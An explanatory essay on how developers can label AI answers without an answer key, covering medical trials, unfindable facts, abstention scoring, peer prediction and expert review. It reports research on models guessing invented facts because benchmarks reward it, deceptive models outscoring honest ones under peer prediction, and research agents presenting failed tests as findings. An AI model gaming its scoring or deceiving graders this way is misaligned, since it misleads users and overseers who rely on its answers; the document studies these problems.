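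Patients' behavior isn't a reliable substitute for physicians' judgment either. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medication, according to a physician, sought care elsewhere after the visit, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues suspect that people look elsewhere when they feel they didn't get the medicine they needed, so a parent given unnecessary amoxicillin may be more satisfied than one given good advice.

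### How many patients a trial would need

The physicians could be right about the errors even though the trial found no clear benefit. The 2025 figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in roughly 57% of visits without the tool. But only 4.3% of the patients who answered the follow-up call weren't feeling better. Most of these errors evidently didn't stop patients from feeling better within eight days.

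Suppose that AI Consult really does prevent 13% of treatment errors. If such errors caused every treatment failure and were all equally likely to do so, failures would fall by 13%, from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Some failures have other causes, such as an illness that gets worse despite correct treatment, so a fall to 1.8% is a more cautious guess. The number of patients needed in each group to detect a fall from p₁ to p₂ is approximately:

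n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With p₁ = 0.020 and p₂ = 0.018:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0177) / 0.000004 ≈ 73,000

The two groups together would need about 146,000 patients. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues assumed that this raises the required number by half, which would bring the total to about 219,000.

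They designed their trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which by the same formula requires only about 2,300 patients per group before allowing for clustering. With the number of patients they analyzed, they had roughly a 10% chance of detecting a fall to 1.8%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference.

The trial makes a large short-term benefit unlikely. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. But this range includes both no benefit and the small benefit expected if the physicians were right about the errors.

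How the clinicians used the tool may also have limited the benefit. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, they followed the advice fully in 19.5% and partly in 57.3%. Fourteen days is too short to see most of the benefit of treating high blood pressure. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, another co-author, points out that many primary care conditions get better on their own, so better clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly.

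Such small differences make patient outcomes poor labels for individual answers. Suppose treatment fails for 1.8% of patients who follow one answer and 2.0% of those who follow the other. If a developer compares pairs of patients, one from each group, their outcomes will differ in only about 3.7% of pairs. In 53% of those, the patient whose treatment failed will be the one who followed the worse answer. The developer would need a very large number of patients to learn which advice was better, and a physician who can recognize the error in the notes would be far more useful.

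### When experts were wrong together

Physicians can also agree on a treatment that harms patients. In the 1980s, cardiologists commonly prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs reduced the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo, and more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo.

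A rater in 1985 who consulted leading cardiologists and read every published study would probably still have approved an answer that recommended flecainide. A heart tracing would have seemed to confirm the answer by showing fewer extra beats. Nobody had yet run the trial that could show whether patients lived longer, so even an ideal rater would have lacked the information needed to judge the answer.

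A medical reversal occurs when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than doing less, or is worse. *A Decade of Reversal* (Vinay Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 contradicted it. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) identified 396 reversals.

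These numbers don't mean that 40% of accepted medical advice is wrong. Researchers are more likely to test an established practice if they already doubt it, so a practice that everyone trusts may never enter the sample. Leading journals may also prefer surprising results.

The reversal rate also depends on which trials are in the denominator. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers 1,542 randomized trials published in leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. Only 495 of them tested an established practice. The researchers counted 64 reversals, which is 4% of all the trials, or 13% of those that tested an established practice.

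A trial that contradicts earlier advice can also be wrong. The cancer researchers started with 68 possible reversals and dropped four because systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a question, had refuted them. For another 41, nobody had yet combined the results of several trials in a meta-analysis.

A developer can store the date and guideline version with every medical label, so that if a trial later overturns a practice, the developer can find the labels that relied on it and have physicians review them. Errors in advice that no trial has tested may never be corrected this way, no matter how many physicians approved it.

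## Facts that no search can find

For some questions, no trial or later event will ever settle the answer. Suppose a user asks what Ferdinand de Lesseps ate for breakfast on the day the Suez Canal opened. The question has a correct answer, but if nobody wrote it down, no rater will ever find it.

### Why the record is missing

A fact can be out of reach for any of these reasons:

- Nobody recorded it. The breakfast is probably an example.
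- The record is lost. A fire in 1921 ruined much of the 1890 US census, and the government later destroyed nearly all the rest, so a rater can't look up who lived in a particular Chicago house that year.
- The record is private or secret. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an AI model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai's passport has the date, but a rater can't open it.
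- Nobody has measured the quantity. An example is the number of fish in a particular lake this morning.

Some of these facts can still be discovered or estimated. A copy of a lost record sometimes turns up in an attic, and a biologist could estimate how many fish there are by netting a sample before the number changes.

### What an empty search shows

A rater who searches for a claim and finds nothing can't tell why. The claim may be false, it may be true but on an obscure page that the search engine ranks too low, or it may be true but not recorded anywhere.

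How much an empty search counts against a claim depends on how likely a record would be if the claim were true. Suppose that half of the claims a rater sees are true, that a search confirms a true claim with probability s, and that it never confirms a false one. After an empty search, the chance that the claim is true is:

0.5(1 − s) / [0.5(1 − s) + 0.5] = (1 − s)/(2 − s)

If a model claims that a large city has a metro, s might be 0.98, and an empty search lowers the chance that the claim is true from 50% to about 2%. For the claim about the breakfast, s might be 0.02, and an empty search lowers the chance only to about 49%.

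Researchers have written opposite rules into their fact-checking software. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia entries written by a language model, allows the verdict "refuted" only when the evidence contradicts the claim. It warns that without this rule, a naive judge treats missing evidence as refutation and inflates the measured rate of false claims. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) tells its checker to mark a claim as refuted when a thorough search finds nothing to support it. Each rule can suit the kind of claim it is used on. A scientific consensus is usually documented in papers, so s is high, but many true details about a minor subject are not documented anywhere.

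### The "not enough evidence" verdict

Fact-checking datasets usually have a third verdict for claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. Two well-known examples are FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) and AVeriTeC (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023).

| | FEVER | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 185,445, based on Wikipedia sentences | 4,568, taken from fact-checkers' articles |
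| Where annotators looked | Wikipedia | The web, limited to pages from before the claim |
| "Not enough" verdicts | 24.5% of training claims | 9.2% of training claims, 6.2% of test claims |
| Agreement on all verdicts (kappa) | 0.68, on 7,506 claims | 0.62 or 0.50, depending on the formula, on 100 claims |

Neither percentage estimates how often facts are unfindable. FEVER's annotators could use only Wikipedia and were advised to spend no more than two to three minutes on each claim. Thorne and colleagues told them to label "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough" even if a page called her a Colombian singer, because people can have two citizenships. A search beyond Wikipedia might settle the matter. FEVER's test set was also designed to have exactly one third of its claims under each verdict. AVeriTeC, by contrast, probably understates how often facts are unfindable, because its claims come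 from articles in which a journalist had already found something to report. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also discarded speculation about the future.

The kappa values cover all verdicts together, so they don't show how well annotators agree on "not enough information". Other datasets suggest that many disagreements involve this verdict. When annotators for *AmbiFC* (2021) judged whether a passage supported a claim, they split between "neutral" and a definite verdict about 31,100 times, but between "supported" and "refuted" only about 6,200 times. This may simply be because neutral passages were common. *HoVer* (2020) merged "refuted" and "not enough information" into one category because annotators found them too hard to tell apart.

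Annotators can also agree that evidence is insufficient without agreeing on what is wrong with it. Two annotators in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) chose the same main label for 94.4% of scientific claims. Of the 215 claims that both considered unsettled, they agreed on the type of insufficiency for only 54.9%. A developer needs to know the type to decide whether to buy a better search engine or give up on the question.

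Models are worse at recognizing these cases. Schlichtkrull and colleagues' baseline system had an F1 score of 0.59 on the "not enough evidence" verdict when it was given the annotators' evidence, and 0.16 when it had to search for evidence itself. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in a later AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on this verdict.

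*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested models on 300 claims after replacing the relevant evidence with passages collected for other claims. A small model still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the claims. Across the systems tested, 63% to 81% of such verdicts matched the reference label, so the models may have used knowledge from training. Such knowledge helps with well-known facts, but a developer can't rely on a model rater to report that evidence is missing.

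### Three rules for labeling the claim

Suppose one answer to the breakfast question is "bread, fruit and coffee" and the other is "I don't know, and I doubt that anyone recorded it." The developer has at least three options.

**One option is to count unfindable claims as false.** The answer with the invented breakfast then loses the comparison, and the model learns not to invent details. SAFE comes close to this rule, because it marks a claim as unsupported when it finds nothing. But if 30 of 100 unfindable claims are true, 30 of the labels are wrong, and the model learns to avoid true but obscure facts along with invented ones.

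Ignoring claims that no search can confirm or refute produces no wrong labels, but it also doesn't penalize made-up details. An answer with three supported facts and ten made-up details gets the same factual score as one with the three facts alone, and a rater who likes detail may prefer the longer answer.

A rater can reward "I don't know" without knowing what de Lesseps ate. But the rater must recognize that the question has no findable answer, or the model could earn the same reward by saying "I don't know" about the canal's opening date. The developer therefore also needs questions with known answers, on which a correct answer earns more than "I don't know."

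### When guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model that is right with probability c earns c on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it should guess whenever c is above zero. Even a random birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, earns more on average than "I don't know".

If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score of a guess is:

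c − k(1 − c)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining scores zero, a guess made with confidence c has a positive expected score only when c > k/(1 + k). Guessing is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence when the penalty is 1, above 75% when it is 3, and above 90% when it is 9. For a birthday guessed at random, abstaining is better at any penalty above 1/364 of a point.

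Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep inventing facts partly because most tests use the first scheme. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Developers choose and tune models to do well on such tests, so a model that abstains when uncertain can score lower than one that guesses. Search doesn't remove the incentive, because when it finds nothing, guessing still scores better on average than abstaining.

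Results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much the scoring matters. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini leads gpt-5-thinking-mini by two percentage points. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, then per 100 questions gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26k and o4-mini scores 24 − 75k, so gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher once k exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04.

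Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the required confidence t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. This is the same formula solved for k. (Their preprint gives a penalty of 2 for 75% confidence, but *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out that it should be 3.) They argue that a single model could then do best at every threshold, because each question would state which one applied.

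The penalty works as intended only if the grader knows which guesses are wrong. If a rater can't check an answer and accepts it with probability b because it sounds plausible, the model scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining whenever b is above k/(1 + k), however unlikely the guess is to be right. If raters accept "bread, fruit and coffee" 80% of the time and the penalty k is 3, the guess earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average. If the guess has a 5% chance of being right, a grader who knew the truth would give it an average of −2.8. So the developer has to train the model to abstain on questions with known answers and hope that it also abstains when the facts can't be found.

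### Replies to Kalai and colleagues

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, repeats the argument about scoring. Later papers mostly question how broadly the argument applies.

A model may invent an answer because it lacks the knowledge or because training rewarded guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them empirically. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model knows about equally little in both cases, but the honest reply differs. The paper presents this comparison as a complement to their argument, not a correction.

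There is also evidence that models don't always guess. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) let GPT-4o abstain without giving it a confidence threshold. The model abstained more often when its confidence was low, and was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, as it would be if a wrong answer lost it about 3.3 points. Its training evidently made it somewhat cautious, despite the benchmarks.

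An earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which the 2025 paper extends, is open to a theoretical objection. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, the framework defines a fact as a statement that the source documents could contain, so a true statement that appears in no document would count as a hallucination. This is harmless for a question like the canal date, but it fails to distinguish false statements from unrecorded ones. The 2025 paper avoids the problem by defining hallucinations as plausible falsehoods.

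Training a model to abstain is also harder than the formula implies. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 0 points for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so that training distinguishes the two. If a model attempts a hard question four times, and is wrong three times and abstains once, the average reward is −0.75. The abstention scores 0.75 above average, so training makes it more likely. This happens often early in training, when correct answers are rare. *KARL* (2026) calls the result an "abstention trap", in which the model abstains on everything. All its attempts then earn the same reward, so it stops learning before it has found the correct answers.

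The size of the reward for abstaining therefore matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Following a threshold that changes from question to question seems harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cites earlier researchers who failed to train one model to do this, and others who argued that a single model lacks the capacity. It tries to overcome the problem with a different training method.

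### The Bayesian truth serum

Abstaining is the right response when nobody knows anything. But sometimes many people or models each know a little, and a developer wants to reward honest answers without an answer key. Researchers have developed scoring rules for this case that compare the answers with one another.

Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

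score of an answer = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean. People also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

One example is a puzzle from the slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026). A circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3. How many times does it rotate? Most people say 3, the ratio of the radii, but the correct answer is 4, because following the curve adds a full turn.

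Suppose 70 of 100 people answer 3 and predict that 90% will agree with them. The other 30 answer 4, but know that the puzzle is deceptive and predict that 75% will say 3. The average predicted shares are about 85% for 3 and 13% for 4. The scores are:

- for 3: ln(0.70/0.85) ≈ −0.20
- for 4: ln(0.30/0.13) ≈ 0.82

The minority wins, even though the person running the survey can't solve the puzzle.

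This rule rewards honest answers if there are many respondents, they all start with the same beliefs about how common each opinion is, and each treats their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the answer is 4 will then expect 4 to be more common than the average person predicts, so answering 4 should earn them the most.

The rule rewards honest opinions, which can still be wrong. Suppose 95 people answer 3, five answer 4, and everyone predicts a split of 90 to 10. The wrong answer, 3, is now more common than predicted and scores 0.05, while the correct answer, 4, scores −0.69. According to the slides, this puzzle appeared on the 1982 SAT, an American college entrance exam, and the person who wrote it got the answer wrong.

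### Reciprocal scoring

Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 for forecasts that nobody can check against an outcome. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters, and earns more the closer the prediction is to that median.

A shop owner who signed a lease beside a tram stop will never learn how her shop would have done elsewhere. A developer could ask two groups for the chance that it would have survived elsewhere, then score each answer in the first group against the second group's median. If that median is 60%, an answer of 65% has a squared error of 0.0025, and an answer of 90% has a squared error of 0.09.

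This encourages honesty if the groups can't communicate and each forecaster expects the other group to be well informed and to aim for the truth. Each forecaster's best guess about the other group's forecast is then their own best estimate.

If both groups rely on the same misleading statistic, they will confirm each other's mistake. Suppose the true chance is 30%, and one forecaster knows this but also knows that everyone else believes 60%. Her error is 0.09 if she honestly reports 30% and zero if she reports 60% like the others. The rule therefore penalizes a forecaster for knowing something the others don't, provided she realizes they don't know it.

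### Peer prediction for language models

The Bayesian truth serum belongs to a larger family of methods called peer prediction. Qiu and colleagues adapted one of them to language models in a paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which can be much weaker, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without and then with another model's answer in view. The model whose answer served as the clue earns:

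ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer)

Suppose the weak model gives Bob's answer a probability of 20% and raises it to 60% after reading Alice's. Alice earns ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.10. If she had written something misleading that lowered the probability to 10%, she would have earned −0.69. This scoring is based on the idea that a well-informed answer helps predict other answers, including the mistakes that less informed models will make.

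Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff. They call the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic and prove an approximate version of the result for large groups of models whose beliefs differ but come from the same population.

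They tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, hiding the correct answers from the scoring. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the scores came from a model with only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

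Ordinary model judges did worse than chance at recognizing deception by models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak model depends more on the clue because it can't work out the answer itself, so a misleading clue does more damage.

However, the results varied a lot between pairs of models. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered once honestly and once deceptively, a Qwen scorer with half a billion parameters gave the honest answer the higher score on 80.3% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter scorer, the figure was 44.3%, below the 50% expected from chance.

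Peer prediction is also better at detecting deception than at recognizing correct answers. Its best correlation with the correctness of individual answers was 0.19, compared with 0.24 for a 7-billion-parameter judge. Such correlations tend to be low because an answer is either right or wrong while the score varies continuously, so Qiu and colleagues also compared average scores with average accuracy by subject. That correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge, the category closest to birthdays and breakfasts, it was −0.56, meaning that higher scores went with lower accuracy.

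A shared error defeats this method too. If Alice and Bob both learned from the same website that the canal opened in 1859, Alice's answer makes Bob's easy to predict and gets a high score. Deliberate lies can also defeat it. In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter scorer, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored higher. A much smaller scorer was less affected, though its results were mixed when three of the four models lied.

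A fact that only one model knows causes a different problem. If Alice alone knows Kalai's birthday, stating it doesn't help anyone predict what Bob will say, so she earns nothing for it. In their slides, the researchers suggest using a large and varied group, so that Alice can never be sure she is the only one who knows, but they say they aren't satisfied with this solution. If no model knows what de Lesseps ate, "bread, fruit and coffee" may still earn a high score, because other models would guess a French breakfast too.

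## Novel research claims and expertise that no rater has

Nobody outside Adam Kalai's circle can look up his birthday, because the record is private. On a hard question in quantum chemistry, by contrast, a rater may have every relevant textbook and still be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. A developer can solve that problem by hiring a chemist, unless the question is so new that chemists don't know the answer either.

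### Expert questions with the internet allowed

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues measured how far capable people with web access fall behind experts. Their test, GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, then reviewed and tried answering one another's. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes this as an unusually expensive way to build a test.

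*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarizes the results. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the question's field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting answers that the experts later called mistakes. Highly skilled people from outside the field spent over 30 minutes per question on average and could use the whole web, but they got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

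A person who knew the answer to 12% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 34% (0.12 + 0.88/4). If the same person saw only two answers, one of them right, they would pick the right one 56% of the time (0.12 + 0.88/2). After half an hour of work, such a rater's preference label would be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The same calculation gives the experts about 77%. These conversions are rough because real people don't guess evenly, and a plausible wrong option may attract a non-expert more than the right one.

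When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 hard questions. GPT-6 Astra now scores 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, and Epoch AI calls GPQA "clearly saturated." The model's 96.3% can't be compared directly with the experts' 65%, because the experts' score is for the larger set, while Diamond contains only questions that both of the experts who tested them answered correctly.

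Anyone can grade these answers because the question writers supplied a key. When a chemist asks a chat assistant about her own unpublished reaction, there is no key, so a rater who can't follow the chemistry has to find some other reason to believe one answer over another.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) studied this predicament in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* A novice hears two experts contradict each other on a subject she can't judge and has to decide which one to believe. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence she might use:

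- the arguments the two experts give
- whether other experts agree with them
- their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

The novice can't assess premises that only a specialist understands, but she can watch how two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other keeps changing the subject, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Answering objections is weaker evidence of knowledge when a language model does it, because the model can write a fluent rebuttal in defense of a wrong answer. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers as they researched them.

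Agreement counts only to the extent that the experts would have disagreed if the claim were false. In terms of odds:

odds after an endorsement = odds before × P(endorses if true) / P(endorses if false)

Suppose a reviewer endorses 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. One endorsement doubles the odds that the claim is true, and a second from an independent reviewer doubles them again. If the second reviewer just repeats the first, the second endorsement doesn't change the odds. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he says.

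A developer who asks several models the same question may be in a similar position. *APRES* (2026) had language models review research papers and found that the models disagreed with one another less than human review committees do, particularly when the models came from the same family. This could mean that the models are better judges or that they learned the same mistakes from similar training data, and a developer can't tell which from the disagreement rate.

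A model's closest equivalent to a university degree is its score on a test such as GPQA. The score shows that the model can answer questions that people have already answered, so it is good evidence of the model's ability in ordinary graduate chemistry but much weaker evidence that the model is right about the unpublished reaction.

Goldman's fourth kind of evidence is an expert's conflict of interest, such as working for the company that makes the drug they are assessing. A model may have a similar bias, though not a financial one, if its developer trained it on the approval of raters like this one, because that training favors whatever raters find convincing.

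Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can't evaluate an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when he makes it, but she can check it on the day by looking at the sky. The result is a delayed label, and a developer can collect many such labels for a model in each field. Track records work for eclipses because eclipses recur and the method of predicting them stays the same. But a model that proposes a new kind of battery has made few earlier proposals of that kind, and most of those may still be untested.

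Raters also face a difficulty that Goldman's novice doesn't. The two answers in a comparison often come from the same model, so the credentials, interests and track record behind them are the same. A rater can use these to judge how far to trust the model in general, but only the arguments and the views of others can help the rater choose between the answers.

### Two committees and the same papers

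When a claim is new, researchers ask other researchers to judge it. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice tested how repeatable those judgments are by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisited the 2014 experiment, which they had run as the conference's program chairs. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

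| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random acceptance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Committees did better than chance, but about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had drawn different reviewers. Committees agreed least on which papers were the best. In 2021, the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentation and agreed on only three. Labels will probably be especially noisy when a developer asks raters to pick out outstanding research.

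Some of this disagreement is harmless. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the reviews from both sides to senior committee members who had handled the disputed papers. In 48% of the responses, they said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found a wrong proof, a flawed method or close earlier work that the other had missed. Both committees had the same paper, so the one that missed the problem lacked the competence or attention to find it.

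In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) modeled public review scores from ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Huang estimated disagreement between two hypothetical committees at 20% to 25% for 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend. When Huang tested the model against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it somewhat overestimated how consistent reviewers were.

Preference labels compare two answers, and there the figures are worse. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences to calculate how often reviewers agree on which of two papers is better. They agreed 61.0% of the time. Suppose there is a right verdict on each pair and every reviewer reaches it independently with the same probability a. Two reviewers then agree with probability:

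a² + (1 − a)² = 0.61, so a ≈ 0.73

So about 27% of the labels would be wrong. That estimate may be too high, because it comes from comparing scores that different people gave to different papers. A rater who read both papers might do better.

### What more reviewers would add

Cortes and Lawrence divided each 2014 score into the part that all reviewers of the paper share, the reviewer's general strictness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed strictness, the shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the personal part 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation in scores was opinion that no other reviewer shared.

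Averaging should reduce the personal part. If each committee has three reviewers, the correlation between two committees' average scores should be:

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) ≈ 0.75

The actual figure was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the prediction for two single reviewers. For committees of three to reach 0.55, the shared part would have to be only about 29% of the variation. Individual reviewers' judgments may therefore have less in common than the paper suggests.

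Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) analyzed the 2021 reviews claim by claim in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*. They estimate that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that a large pool of reviewers would raise. Only a third of reviewers' claims also came up in the other committee. Of the criticisms that can be checked against the paper, 18.2% were clearly refuted by it. A language model made that last judgment from the final version of each paper, which may include an answer added in response to the criticism.

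Liu and colleagues then built a rater aid, a checklist of common problems that software can check in the paper. In a small study with 20 people, the NeurIPS checklist cut the squared error of their paper rankings from 0.48 to 0.22, measured against the conference's own 2021 ranking. Liu and colleagues explain that a paper's true quality is unobservable even if it exists, so they aim for the average opinion of all eligible reviewers. A checklist can bring three reviewers closer to what 300 would say, but if the 300 share a mistaken belief, it also makes the three more likely to adopt it.

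### Ratings before and after the work

When a model proposes a research idea, the rater has only a plan to judge, without the results that reviewers of a finished paper can read. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well ratings of such plans hold up after someone carries them out.

In an earlier study, experts rated proposals for new ways of prompting language models, some written by researchers and the others by an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea to carry out. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers didn't know who had written their idea and could change details of the experiments but not the core method. They worked for 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also didn't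 know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers.

| Average score, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the work, and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. With only 43 ideas, the final difference could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. For most measures, an idea's score before the work was only weakly correlated with its score afterwards.

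The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Those who saw only a proposal often assumed that the method would work, and one admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict." Reviewers of the finished papers could see that a method barely beat a simpler one. That result didn't exist at the proposal stage, so no amount of expertise would have supplied it. The later reviewers also complained about missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, some of which a more careful reader might have noticed in the proposal.

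Another possible explanation is that the researchers weakened the AI ideas while carrying them out. In six cases, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

Delayed labels like these are expensive. The average project cost about $2,660 in pay, at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and its reviews cost another $210. Testing and reviewing both ideas in each of 40,000 comparisons would cost about $230 million before computing costs. The projects also covered only ideas that one person could test within three months, which excludes most ideas in medicine.

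### Agents and unpublished questions

The people most competent to judge a new result may be those who have just spent months on the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recruited such people to grade the work of AI agents. The agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and the open web, but not the papers themselves. Members of the original research teams then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

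The reviewers gave one paper a score of 2 out of 6 and the other paper a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had handled the engineering without help and started from hypotheses much like the researchers' own. But they dropped those hypotheses after small tests and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer called it "a huge leap" for the agent to try a few signals and conclude that no signal could work. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

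These verdicts are more convincing than those of an ordinary conference reviewer. The graders knew the question thoroughly, and the agents couldn't have copied a published answer. However, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Grading took so much expert time that Kirgis and colleagues could study only two questions. The method also needs a team that has already worked on the question, so it can't be used to label answers to a question that nobody has tried to answer.

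The agents also had AI review their drafts. Their own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, though it mixed the serious ones with minor complaints. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so they can't tell whether the subagent recognized quality or would have rejected anything. A developer who wants to use a model as the rater would need to know which. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

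### 722 manuscripts and a proof checker

In mathematics, software can check some proofs when competent raters are scarce. On October 6, 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model it has not made public. Many come with machine-checked proofs in Lean. OpenAI says the results without a formal proof could contain errors. The Next Web's report on the release mentions work on the Riemann zeta function and on a case of the Hodge conjecture, subjects on which few people could referee a paper.

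The release is too recent for specialists to have worked through the manuscripts that lack formal proofs. If there are 200 such manuscripts and each takes a specialist two weeks, checking them all would take one person about eight years, and the work needs many different specialists. Lean can check a formal proof in far less time.

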